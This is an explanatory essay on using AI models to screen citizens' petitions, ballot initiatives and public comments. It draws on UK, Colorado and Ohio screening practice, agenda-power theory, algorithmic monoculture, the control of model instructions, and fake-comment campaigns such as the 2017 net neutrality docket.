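# AI systems as gatekeepers for citizens' petitions, ballot initiatives and public comments

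## What does it mean to screen citizens' proposals, and who does it now?

Many governments let members of the public petition parliament, draft a law and try to get it onto the ballot, or comment on a regulation that an agency plans to adopt. Before voters, legislators or senior officials consider one of these citizen proposals, someone screens it by checking whether it meets the rules and whether it repeats an earlier one, and by deciding how to describe it officially and how much attention to give it. The screener is usually a public employee applying published rules, but a fixed legal test or an AI model can also do the job.

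### A petition to the UK Parliament

UK Parliament's record of the petition "Do not introduce Digital ID cards" gives the date of each step. A member of the public submitted it on Parliament's website on 12 June 2025. By 17 June it had the five supporters that a petition needs before staff will check it, according to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*. Staff then compared the text with the published standards, and the petition opened for signature on 9 July, 22 days after it had qualified for a check. It passed 10,000 signatures on 3 September, which obliged the government to respond, and 100,000 on 22 September, the level at which a committee of MPs considers a debate. The debate took place on 8 December, and nearly three million people had signed by the time the petition closed in January 2026.

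Around three quarters of petitions fail the staff check, according to UK Parliament's *What if a constituent's e-petition has been rejected?*, most often because they make the same request as a petition already published. House of Commons employees do the checking. UK Parliament told one suspicious petitioner that these employees are not part of the Government or the Civil Service.

Staff can also redirect petitioners or suggest new wording. In response to a petition headed *Reform the UK petitions system*, staff said they could not tell what action it called for, invited its creator to try again with specific changes, and listed two open petitions with similar aims. A creator who signs one of those instead is supporting another person's wording. According to a rejection notice reproduced in Repetition.me's *Have your say on government e-petitions*, staff may also offer alternative text that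 would meet the standards.

The Petitions Committee screens petitions again after they have gathered signatures. It has up to 11 backbench MPs (members without government or opposition front-bench posts), with seats shared in proportion to party strength. Petitions with 100,000 signatures almost always get a debate, but the committee can decline one if MPs have debated the issue recently or will do so soon. It can also choose a petition with far fewer signatures for debate.

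### A ballot initiative in Colorado and in Ohio

A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional amendment that citizens propose and voters decide on if enough people sign a petition for it. New America's *A Case for (Responsibly) Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States* counts 26 states with some form of initiative law. In 21 of them, citizens can currently use the process to propose statutes or amendments.

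Colorado does its main check before proponents collect signatures. Legislative staff first discuss the draft with its proponents at a public hearing. The measure then goes to the title board, whose three members come from the Secretary of State's office, the Attorney General's office and the legislature's legal staff. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Ballot Initiatives*, the board decides whether the measure keeps to one subject, as the state constitution requires, and if so writes the ballot title, the official short description that signers and voters read. Anyone dissatisfied after a rehearing can appeal to the Colorado Supreme Court, and opponents appeal more often than proponents.

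Initiative #158 went through nearly all of this process. It would have required a public vote on most large new state fees and defined "fee" in the constitution. The board approved it in October 2025 and reworded its summary in November. An opponent from a progressive policy group appealed, and on 9 March 2026 the Supreme Court blocked the measure because the new definition was a second subject (Colorado Politics, 2026, *Colorado Supreme Court blocks ballot initiative defining ‘fees’*).

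Initiative #286, which would have created a constitutional right to know the affairs of government, was stopped earlier in the process. The title board rejected it by two votes to one on 15 April 2026, at a session with 60 proposals on the agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado title board rejects government transparency measure, backers plan appeal* (2026). A rehearing produced the same split. Nobody may gather signatures for an initiative until the board has approved a title, as Roberts explains in *After rehearing, title board again rejects proposed right-to-know constitutional ballot initiative*.

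Colorado's title board routinely rewrites the titles of proposed initiatives. Entries in the Colorado Secretary of State's *2025-2026 Initiative Filings, Agendas & Results* show the board finding that a proposal has a single subject, amending the staff's draft title and setting the final one, all in one hearing. Under the Secretary of State's *Initiative Procedures & Guidelines*, proponents may collect signatures while an appeal is pending, but if the court's decision changes the title, those signatures no longer count, which can undo months of campaigning.

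Proponents filed more than 400 initiatives for Colorado's 2026 cycle, and 14 will appear on the ballot (Kiowa County Press, *14 measures will appear on Colorado’s statewide ballot in 2026*). The board did not stop all the others. The sponsors of #158 alone filed nearly two dozen tax and fee measures within a few months, so many filings are probably variants that their sponsors never meant to take to the ballot. Other campaigns run out of money or collect too few signatures. Every initiative state sets a minimum number of signatures, and *Putting the Initiative Back Together*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this requirement in practice measures fundraising more than public support.

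In Ohio, an elected politician, the attorney general, makes the first decision on a proposed amendment by choosing whether to certify its proponents' summary. A ballot board then decides whether the petition contains one amendment or several, and can divide it, before anyone collects signatures for the ballot, according to The Akron Legal News. One group spent four years at the first step with a proposal to end qualified immunity, a legal doctrine that shields police officers and other government employees from many civil lawsuits. Attorney General Dave Yost rejected its language eight times from 2021 on, according to WOUB. WYSU's *Ohio's AG approves qualified immunity issue he opposes* (2025) reports that Yost, who opposed the proposal, certified the summary in April 2025 only after the US Supreme Court declined to suspend a lower court's order.

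### A comment on a proposed federal rule

US federal agencies make most of their regulations through a process called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments for a set period, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final version. Anyone can comment without collecting signatures or getting permission.

Suppose a nurse writes to an agency about a proposed rule on hospital staffing and points out that its formula ignores night shifts. Agency employees or contractors open the comment. They may keep it off the public docket (the online file for the rule) if it contains obscenities or someone's private medical details. If it resembles a form letter from a union campaign, they may group it with thousands of others and read only one. Otherwise they tag it by topic and pass it to whoever handles that topic, who summarizes the comments in a few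 paragraphs for the officials writing the final rule.

The nurse's comment can be lost at any of these points even if nobody rejects it. If a contractor files it under "general support for higher staffing", the remark about night shifts is not passed on. A court can later strike down a rule because the agency ignored a significant objection, but only if someone notices the omission and pays for a lawsuit.

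### Four things a screener can do

Across all three channels the screener's actions come down to four.

Rejecting a proposal means refusing to let it proceed. Normally the screener cites a ground for rejection, which is a published reason for which it may turn proposals away. The proposer then has a dated decision and a stated reason that they can dispute.

Merging means treating a proposal as a copy of another, and routing means sending it to a particular desk or a different body. Both save labour and can be right. But two petitions on the same subject may propose different remedies, and merging them leaves one remedy with no petition of its own. A misrouted comment ends up with someone who has no power over the part of the rule it addresses.

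Ranking orders proposals by novelty or importance so that busy people read the top ones first. Its effect depends on how far down the list they get. If an agency has 20,000 comments and time to read 500 closely, the comment ranked 501st fares no better than one the agency discarded. Its author isn't notified, because the agency never formally rejected it.

A summary replaces the proposer's words with shorter ones, and most readers then see only the summary. The ballot title is the clearest example, since many voters will never read the full text of a measure. The same people may both screen a measure and summarize it. In Colorado, the same three officials let measure #158 through and then decided how to describe it.

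Merging, routing, ranking and summarising can all keep a proposal from being seen, and they are harder to notice than rejection. This is one form of agenda power, the influence that comes from deciding what others may decide on. An account of AI screening that covered only automatic rejection would therefore miss most of what AI does now.

### How a language model sorts proposals

In parliaments and federal agencies, AI so far mostly groups similar submissions, labels them and advises the staff who decide. It has no comparable role yet in ballot initiatives, where officials and judges still rule on each measure.

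The newer tools use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This ability also lets them sort texts into categories. The operator writes instructions that list the possible labels and define each one. For example, the operator might use "yes", "no" and "unclear" to label whether a petition requests a specific action from the national government. Software sends the model these instructions followed by the petition's text, and the model returns a label, often with a sentence of explanation. The system is quick to set up because nobody has to train a new model. The operator can change the rule just as quickly by rewriting the instructions, without anyone outside noticing.

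Checking for duplicates takes an extra step, because the model needs existing petitions to compare with the new one. A search program usually picks out the few that are closest in meaning, and the model then judges whether any of them makes the same request. If the search misses a match, the model never compares it with the new petition.

Some systems attach a confidence score to the label. The software can read the probability that the model gave to its answer, or prompt the model to state a number. Both kinds of score need to be checked against cases that people have already decided, because a score of 0.9 is accurate only if about nine in ten of the labels with that score are correct.

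The label's effect on the public depends on how an office uses it. Two offices could use the same model and instructions, but one may show the label to a clerk as a suggestion, while the other may automatically send a rejection letter for every "no" with a score above 0.95.

### False rejection and false admission

A screener can reject a proposal that met the rules (a false rejection) or admit one that broke them (a false admission). A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 petitions, 750 break the rules, roughly the share that UK staff reject. A screener that misjudges a tenth of each group makes 25 false rejections and 75 false admissions, so it is 90% accurate. One that rejects every petition is still 75% accurate, although it shuts out all 250 petitioners who followed the rules. Requiring higher confidence before rejecting a petition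 will normally reduce false rejections but admit more petitions that break the rules. How to balance the two errors is a policy choice that the model cannot settle.

Opponents are also likely to catch a false admission, because it is public and they have every reason to object, as they did with #158. Often only the proposer knows about a false rejection. The UK Parliament partly corrects this by publishing the text of most petitions it rejects. The exceptions in its *Standards for petitions* include jokes and text that is defamatory, offensive or confidential.

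Both definitions assume that someone can say what the right answer was, but official screeners disagree on hard cases. The Colorado board twice split two to one on #286. On #158, the board and the Supreme Court applied the same rule to the same text and reached opposite results. It is even less clear whether Ohio's eight refusals were correct. The Ohio Attorney General's Office's *Summary of Petition to End Qualified Immunity for Police Officers* (2025) presents the eventual certification as compliance, over the office's objection, with an order that had found the state's initiative process unconstitutional. The order concerned the process, so it does not show whether the earlier summaries met Ohio's rules.

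### Tighter rules for initiatives in 2025 and 2026

Many US states have recently given initiative screeners more rules to apply. In May 2025 the Associated Press counted roughly 40 bills in about a dozen states that had passed at least one legislative chamber and would restrict or revamp the initiative process (Lieb 2025, *Lawmakers want to rein in citizen ballot initiatives with new requirements*). Most of the new restrictions came from Republican lawmakers in states where petitions had put abortion rights, marijuana legalisation and similar causes on the ballot. The sponsors said they were protecting the process from fraud and outside interests.

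Ballotpedia (2026) used a broader count that includes every law enacted on initiatives, referendums and recalls, whether or not it tightened the rules. It counted a record 78 laws in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 41 since 2018, and 37 in 2026 as of 5 August.

Several of the 2025 laws gave screeners new grounds for rejection or new power over wording. Arkansas allowed its attorney general to reject initiatives written above an eighth-grade reading level or in conflict with the US Constitution or federal law. Utah's lieutenant governor can now reject petitions unlikely to provide enough money for what they propose. Missouri shifted some power to rewrite ballot summaries struck down in court from judges to its secretary of state. Some of these tests are much harder to apply than others, since a formula can compute a reading level but lawyers can argue for years over a conflict with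 federal law. Each added ground also creates another way to reject a proposal by mistake.

Voters have mostly rejected limits on ballot measures that legislatures asked them to approve, but one exception bears directly on screening. In June 2026, two thirds of North Dakota's voters approved a single-subject rule for constitutional amendments. According to Ballotpedia (2025), the measure also bars the secretary of state from letting an initiative circulate if it covers more than one subject. In November, voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah rejected 60 percent thresholds for various measures, and Idaho's voters rejected a ban on initiatives about drug policy (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*).

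Missouri and Montana, by contrast, made the initiative a fundamental right. Courts there must now apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, to obstacles to initiative campaigns. *Direct Democracy in State Court* (Boldt, 2024) had found only three states whose courts used that test or something close to it for laws that burden initiatives. An AI screener with the power to reject initiatives in Missouri or Montana would probably have to pass strict scrutiny too.

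## What power does a screener hold over decisions it does not make?

A screener does not vote on a measure's merits, but it can affect the result because voters and legislators can adopt only what reaches them. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence since about 1960, mostly in legislatures and local government. Two of their formal models give a rough idea of how large the influence can be.

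### Choosing the question

Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, pictured the public as a circle that a line could divide in many ways, each producing a different majority. In one of his examples, conservatives in the American South used racial antagonism to keep poor whites from opposing them. A division between rich and poor would probably have left the conservatives outnumbered. He concluded that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

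He did not think any government could avoid choosing which conflicts to take up, because a society has far more possible conflicts than it can fight out at once. Legislatures therefore have many procedures that keep some of them out, and a petitions office is one. If it were abolished, petitions would still be filtered in some other way, for example by which ones MPs happened to notice.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) uses the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. This differs from voting a proposal down because nobody makes the proposal in the first place. In one example, school administrators in a small town had basic grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town and that it settled everything by unanimous vote. A would-be petitioner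 who sees that every earlier petition on a subject failed the check may also keep quiet, and the office will have no record of it.

It is hard to study something that did not happen, but Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe the grievance and the procedures that hold it back. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions confused covert control by particular people with a bias built into the way a community runs. The same confusion could arise with an AI screener. If petitions about prisons keep landing at the bottom of a ranked list, an official may have written an instruction to put them there, or the model may have picked up the pattern from its training text without anyone intending it. Replacing the model would fix the second problem but not the first, because the official could give the new model the same instruction.

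Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished authority from manipulation. People obey an authority because they accept that good reasons could support the order. In manipulation, they comply without recognising the demand or who is making it. A rejection that cites a published ground is a claim to authority, and the petitioner can test it by asking for the reasons. Ranking a comment 501st when officials will read only 500 is closer to manipulation, because the commenter doesn't know that a decision has been made.

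Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, made control of the agenda one of five criteria for a democratic process. He imagined an association in which a few members want the largest property owners to prevail. They accept equal votes and free discussion, but propose that members vote only on items put on the agenda by an executive committee open only to the largest property owners. The committee never has to win a vote, because it keeps any proposal that would hurt its interests off the agenda. Dahl's criterion rules this out by giving the members as a whole final control over the agenda.

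*Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) offers a more usable test than the criterion taken literally, which might seem to condemn every title board and petitions office. Carpenter does not regard restricting an agenda as undemocratic in itself, because nobody can attend to everything. He asks how far the working agenda is from the one people want, how long the gap lasts, whether people have equal chances of adding an item, and whether those left out can effectively contest it.

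Grounds for rejection can block petitions that challenge accepted limits on what a legislature may do. Antislavery campaigners in Britain and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up a subject that much of the earlier debate had assumed they could not or should not touch. A screener applying that assumption would have rejected the petitions as outside the legislature's powers.

### A screener that can only admit or block

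The gatekeeping model is the standard way to work out how much a screener can change an outcome when it can only block a proposal or let it through. The model is associated with Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay, who wrote about legislative committees in 1983.

Suppose policies on some issue, such as spending on a public service, lie on a line from 0 to 100. The status quo is 10. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, wants 40. If the screener lets a proposal through, voters can amend it, and amendments move it to 40 because no other point can beat 40 in a majority vote.

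The screener is therefore choosing between 10 and 40, whatever the proposal originally said. A screener whose ideal point is below the midpoint of 25 is closer to the status quo and blocks the proposal, while one above 25 admits it. Two screeners with nearly identical views, at 24 and 26, produce results 30 points apart. When the screener at 24 blocks the proposal, more than half the voters are worse off.

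Blocking a proposal before a vote can also leave everyone worse off than a veto after the vote would, because it can prevent a compromise. For example, if the status quo is 10 and the screener's ideal policy is 20, the screener prefers anything between 10 and 30 to the status quo. The median voter does too, but if the screener blocks the proposal, policy stays at 10. If the screener instead had a veto after the vote, members would have a reason to stop just short of 30, which both the screener and the median voter would prefer to 10.

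Gatekeepers in real legislatures rarely have the absolute power that the model gives them. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast 1987) recalls that critics of US congressional committees complained in 1885 of "dim dungeons of silence". Yet a majority of the House of Representatives can force a bill out of committee if 218 members sign a discharge petition. Members have seldom managed this, and almost none of the bills they forced out became law. Shepsle and Weingast's explanation is that committee members also take part in the conference that reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, where they get a second chance to change or kill it, so bypassing them earlier achieves little.

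Citizens' proposals can also go before the same screener twice. Colorado's title board decides whether an initiative has a single subject and, if it does, sets its title. Proponents have no equivalent of the discharge petition, since no number of signatures can overrule the board.

The model assumes that screeners act on their own policy preferences. A clerk who honestly applies published standards and doesn't care about the outcome has no threshold at 25. The example shows what a self-interested screener could do, which is a good reason to restrict the grounds for rejection, but it isn't evidence that most screeners behave this way.

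### A screener that also writes the proposal

A screener has more power when it also writes the proposals it screens. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an agenda setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as a school board putting its budget to a local referendum. Voters can't amend the budget, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

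If the status quo on the same line is 10 and the median voter wants 40, that voter will accept anything from 10 to 70, because 70 is as far from 40 as 10 is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) A setter who wants 90 therefore proposes 70 and wins. The table compares the two kinds of screener in this case.

| Screener's ideal point | Result if it can only admit or block | Result if it also writes the proposal |
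|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 90 | 40 | 70 |

A screener who opposes any increase gains nothing from being able to write the proposal. Everyone else in the table does.

The setter's power also depends on how bad the alternative is. With a status quo of 0, the median voter would accept 80, but with a status quo of 30, only 50. In Oregon, school districts often faced a fallback budget of zero or close to it until 1987, when a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this change sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

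A setter who can keep making proposals may do even better. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that she gets her favourite outcome from any starting policy, even when voters are sophisticated. Their proof needs a richer set of policies than a single line. On the line above, a setter who had reached 70 would be stuck, since the median voter would accept only moves back towards 40. Few screeners of citizens' proposals have this power, because they respond to other people's drafts.

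Ballot initiatives don't fit either model neatly. Voters can't amend an initiative, so its proponents make the take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they propose 70, a screener compares that with the status quo of 10 and blocks the initiative if its own ideal point is below 40. Well-informed voters could reject an extreme measure themselves by voting no, which weakens any claim that the screener is blocking it to protect them.

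The argument for protection is stronger when voters know little about the measure. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what its sponsors want, to find when initiatives serve the majority and when they serve well-organised minorities. California's Proposition 22 in 2020 suggests how far voters can misread a measure. It exempted app-based drivers from employee status and from benefits such as a minimum wage. According to *Putting the Initiative Back Together*, a poll found that 40 percent of yes voters described their vote as ensuring livable wages for drivers.

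Control over a measure's title gives a screener some of the setter's power. The screener cannot move the measure along the line, but it can change where voters think the measure is. If a title makes a measure at 40 look like one at 75, the median voter rejects it. If a title makes a measure at 80 look like one at 60, the median voter accepts something worse than the status quo.

Merging proposals can have a similar effect. Carpenter recounts how Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed an amendment for the popular election of US senators by bundling it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Depew probably did this on purpose, but a clerk or software that merges two petitions with different remedies could weaken both by accident.

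### Officials already have this power

Everything so far applies to human screeners, which is the best argument for trying an AI model. Many of the people who now control agendas care strongly about the outcome. Ohio's attorney general opposed the qualified immunity amendment whose summary he kept rejecting. Romer and Rosenthal thought the typical agenda setter in a spending referendum was a professional with a stake in the result, such as a school superintendent, who might sincerely believe the community needed a bigger budget. There is also evidence that judges' politics affect their rulings on initiatives.

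Those who write the rules have interests too. In 2023, when Ohio's voters were about to decide on a constitutional right to abortion, the Republican-majority legislature asked them to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments to 60 percent. The voters refused, and the abortion amendment then passed with 57 percent. Carpenter describes a longer and worse history, in which Southern members of Congress used the Senate and their committee positions for generations to keep first slavery and then civil rights off the agenda.

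A language model has no seat to keep or budget to increase. If it checks only whether a text meets the published rules, the policy a proposal would produce should not affect its decision. That would be an improvement over a screener who blocks everything that threatens the status quo. However, researchers have measured political bias in some models, and a bias can work like an ideal point (a most preferred policy) even if nobody chose it. People with a stake in the outcome may also write the model's instructions.

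### One rule and one set of mistakes

An AI screener can apply the same rule to every proposal at once. That alone is hardly new, since a statute applies to everyone and a single official in Ohio makes the first decision for the whole state. People also want a screener to treat like cases alike.

Uniform screening can deprive petitioners of a second opinion. In the earlier hypothetical batch, a screener wrongly rejects 25 of 250 valid petitions. If all 25 petitioners resubmit and a different reader checks them with an independent one-in-ten chance of error, 22 or 23 will get through. If the same model checks them and repeats its mistakes, none will. Human readers aren't fully independent either, since a hard case is hard for everyone, and Colorado's title board split the same way twice on Initiative #286. A model's answers can also vary between runs, but a petitioner who gets through on a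 second run does so by luck, not because of a fresh hearing.

The problem gets bigger when many public bodies use the same model, which computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose a resident takes one valid idea to a city council, a state legislature and a federal agency, each of which wrongly rejects one valid proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will reject the idea one time in a thousand. If they share a model and it makes the same errors everywhere, all three will reject it one time in ten. Each body is equally accurate in both cases, so none would find the problem by checking its own results.

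Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who all adopt one hiring algorithm can make worse choices as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own method. The result applies only partly to petitions offices, which don't compete for petitions the way employers compete for the same candidates. When public offices share a screening algorithm, the harm falls mainly on people whose proposals every office rejects.

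My three-body example also exaggerates the likely overlap, since the bodies would apply different rules.

A council's test for a valid petition differs from an agency's test for a significant comment, but a weakness in how a model processes text, such as trouble with unusual phrasing or poor grammar, would carry over from one office to the next. Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems to, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

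Officials also share blind spots, often from similar legal training, but no two of them make identical mistakes across thousands of cases, so monoculture is still a concern when AI models are compared with human screeners. The concern is mostly about the future, since AI models in this field now mainly sort and advise. It would become much more serious if several bodies let the same model reject proposals.

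### Losses nobody sees

Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that automated summaries of public input are never neutral, because each summary determines what an institution learns. She is right, but the same applies when a contractor reduces 20,000 comments to a few paragraphs, and either kind of summary could leave out a nurse's remark about night shifts.

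An AI model may well do better here than the current system. It can process every comment, including the thousands that officials have no time to read closely, and might pick out the nurse's point. The office can also store every label and score, so a researcher can sample comments from the bottom of the list. Bachrach and Baratz had no such record of the complaints that their school administrators kept to themselves.

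The gain disappears if officials start reading only the summary instead of the comments they used to read closely. Tired people miss things somewhat haphazardly, so someone will probably notice a point that many commenters make. But a model that fails to recognise a certain kind of objection may miss it every time, however many people raise it.

### Who controls the model

A minister who wanted the UK Parliament's staff to reject more petitions about a scandal would have to persuade House of Commons employees, who don't work for the government. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI screener, one person with access could add an instruction to treat such petitions as unclear, or lower the confidence score needed for an automatic rejection. In the gatekeeping model, that person's ideal point would replace the staff's.

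How much power an official gains from being able to edit a model's instructions depends on the office. An elected attorney general who already makes the decision alone gains little, although he might find it convenient to blame the software. The gain is much greater where independent staff now do the work, because their separate judgment is a check on interference. Replacing them with a model removes that check, even if the model is more accurate.

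People outside the office can also affect the results. A contractor may write the instructions and choose the program that searches for duplicates. The company that trained the model may replace it with a new version that responds differently to the same instructions. Neither has to intend any political effect, and the officials who sign the rejection letters may not know that anything has changed.

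The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three separate questions about the power people exercise through algorithms: what they use it for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. An accurate screener that applies reasonable rules and explains its decisions could do well on the first two and still fail the third if a company or an interested official can alter it at will. Dahl's property holders would also have failed the third, even if every item they put on the agenda had been good.

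An office can publish an AI screener's written instructions, which it cannot do with a human screener's motives. If it also published the date and author of each change, opponents could look for edits made just before a controversial petition. They would still need to test the model itself, because an update by its developer can alter decisions even when the instructions stay the same.

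## Do large volumes of submissions make an AI screener necessary?

In US federal rulemaking, one employee could read every comment on most dockets. The usual argument for giving a model some gatekeeping power, that people send in more than officials can read, is true there of a small number of very large dockets.

### How much there is to read

Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets at Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 federal agencies use. The average number of comments per year rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025, although some of the early growth came from agencies moving onto the site. A few dockets with highly organised campaigns account for most of the increase. The average docket has about 317 comments, but the typical docket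 has far fewer because a few very large ones raise the average.

Evidence on staff time is much weaker. An opinion article in The Hill, *Government regulation doesn’t have to stay stuck in the 20th century*, put the cost of staff time for all dockets active in 2015 at almost $4 billion. But it assumed 77 million comments, 15 minutes of staff time per comment and a cost of $50 an hour, which comes to about $1 billion. The 77 million figure is also nearly four times the number of comments Marcum and Paine found for all years together.

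If each comment takes 15 minutes to read, which is a guess, reading 1.52 million comments a year would take about 190 full-time employees, less than one per agency, and cost $19 million. But comments arrive unevenly. In summer 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants and posted 164,654 comments on them. Reading those alone would take 20 people a year.

Newspapers reported half a million comments on the OMB proposal because the count on Regulations.gov was wrong. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that until September 2026 anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. When they tried this on one docket, its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. A maintenance order for a single Airbus model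 still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Most dockets in their random sample had no such gap between comments received and posted, but an agency that bought software because of its "received" count might be preparing for comments that don't exist. The 300,000 comments that Bloomberg Government's *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* (2025) reported on a major climate proposal could be inflated in the same way.

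Volume is a weaker argument for using AI to screen petitions and initiatives. Nearly three million people signed the UK petition against digital ID cards, but staff had to check its text only once. The 60 proposals on one Colorado title board agenda were a lot for three officials, but far fewer than 164,654 submissions.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

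A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. On the other side, one 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, also in favour. The two sides' fakes nearly cancelled out, so a count of the whole docket would have been a very poor measure of public opinion.

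Law & Crime reports that the broadband industry's contractors got most of the names they used from people who had given personal details in return for marketing offers, such as discounted children's films. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier. According to the industry's internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal of net neutrality rules. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. New York's attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud or broke state law.

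None of this required a language model. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argued in 2021 that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI would make it possible to mass-produce genuine-looking comments.

### Campaigns aimed at local and state regulators

The best-known recent case is less clear-cut than its headlines. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against putting fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board normally receives a handful of emails on an agenda item. Before this vote, it received more than 20,000 opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises "AI-powered" advocacy.

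In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reports that several of the emails came from one CiviClick address under different names, and that another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* goes further than the article, which reports that nobody had established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick has since denied using AI for these emails. Agency insiders thought the emails affected the vote, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a US attorney had warned the board of a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The firm evidence is that at least three people's names appeared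 on emails they knew nothing about.

Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also denied sending emails against air-quality rules that a different firm, Speak4, had delivered in their names. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to constituents' emails about a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents hadn't written them. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. In California, 22 officials have asked prosecutors to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the gas rules, and its claim that all 20,000 comments were AI-generated goes further than the evidence.

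A better measure of AI writing exists for public records requests, which aren't citizen proposals but reach government in much the same way. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) cites researcher David Cuillier's estimate that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests sent to the US Department of Education in July. Before 2025, the share was close to zero.

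### AI-drafted bills

Drafting a law used to take far more skill than writing a comment. In *Fluência sem compreensão* ("Fluency without comprehension"), a study published in August by the Brazilian Senate's research service, Silveira e Silva (2026) argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from drafting to checking. He reports that Senate advisers are finding signs of AI in a growing number of draft bills, but he gives no count.

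His evidence on workload comes mainly from the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives. Its head told Congress in March 2026 that text written elsewhere, whether by a person or a computer, usually takes much longer to review and correct. Current and former staff told Politico that AI drafts often cite existing laws wrongly, and that fixing one can take longer than writing the bill from scratch.

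Silveira e Silva attributes these errors to general-purpose assistants that have no link to official legal databases and so produce the most plausible citation, which may not be the correct one. Tools with access to those databases should remove many of these errors. He also warns that policy choices can enter the text without the sponsor noticing. In his view, the most serious problem is that reviewers check a draft less carefully because it reads well, while sponsors who had little part in writing it don't understand it well enough to defend or amend it. That problem could get worse as the writing improves.

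The study is about legislators and their staff, but a citizen drafting a ballot initiative can use the same AI assistants and often has no drafting office to catch the mistakes.

### Four problems that people call a flood

Complaints about large volumes of submissions treat false identities, duplicate text, low effort and a genuine rise in participation as one problem. A model that reads the submissions helps with some of these much more than others.

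Reading submissions does little to detect false identities, because an email sent with someone's consent can be word for word the same as one sent in the name of a person who has never heard of it. Looking for signs of AI doesn't help much either, because many honest people use AI to write. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated. Such a system could reject a comment from a nurse who asked a chatbot to tidy her English, and accept one that a lobbyist wrote without AI and submitted under a stolen name.

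Software helps most with duplicate text. On a recent water rule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, partly because it posts one representative letter for each mass campaign. At 15 minutes per comment, reading everything received would take 15 people a year, while one person could read the posted comments in three months. Some of the gap may be comments the agency had yet to post. Older software can match identical letters, and a language model can also group letters that AI has reworded.

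Grouping similar comments can hide an original point that someone has added to a form letter. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends tools that can find the unique content in near-identical comments. It also asks agencies to include the copies in any total they report.

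Low effort is harder to detect now that good prose no longer shows that a comment's author spent time on it, though a model can still detect whether the comment gives any reasons. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that sends a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. A planner could reasonably give little weight to an objection that mentions nothing about the site. Low effort is still a poor reason to reject a comment, since one careless line can point out a real error in a rule.

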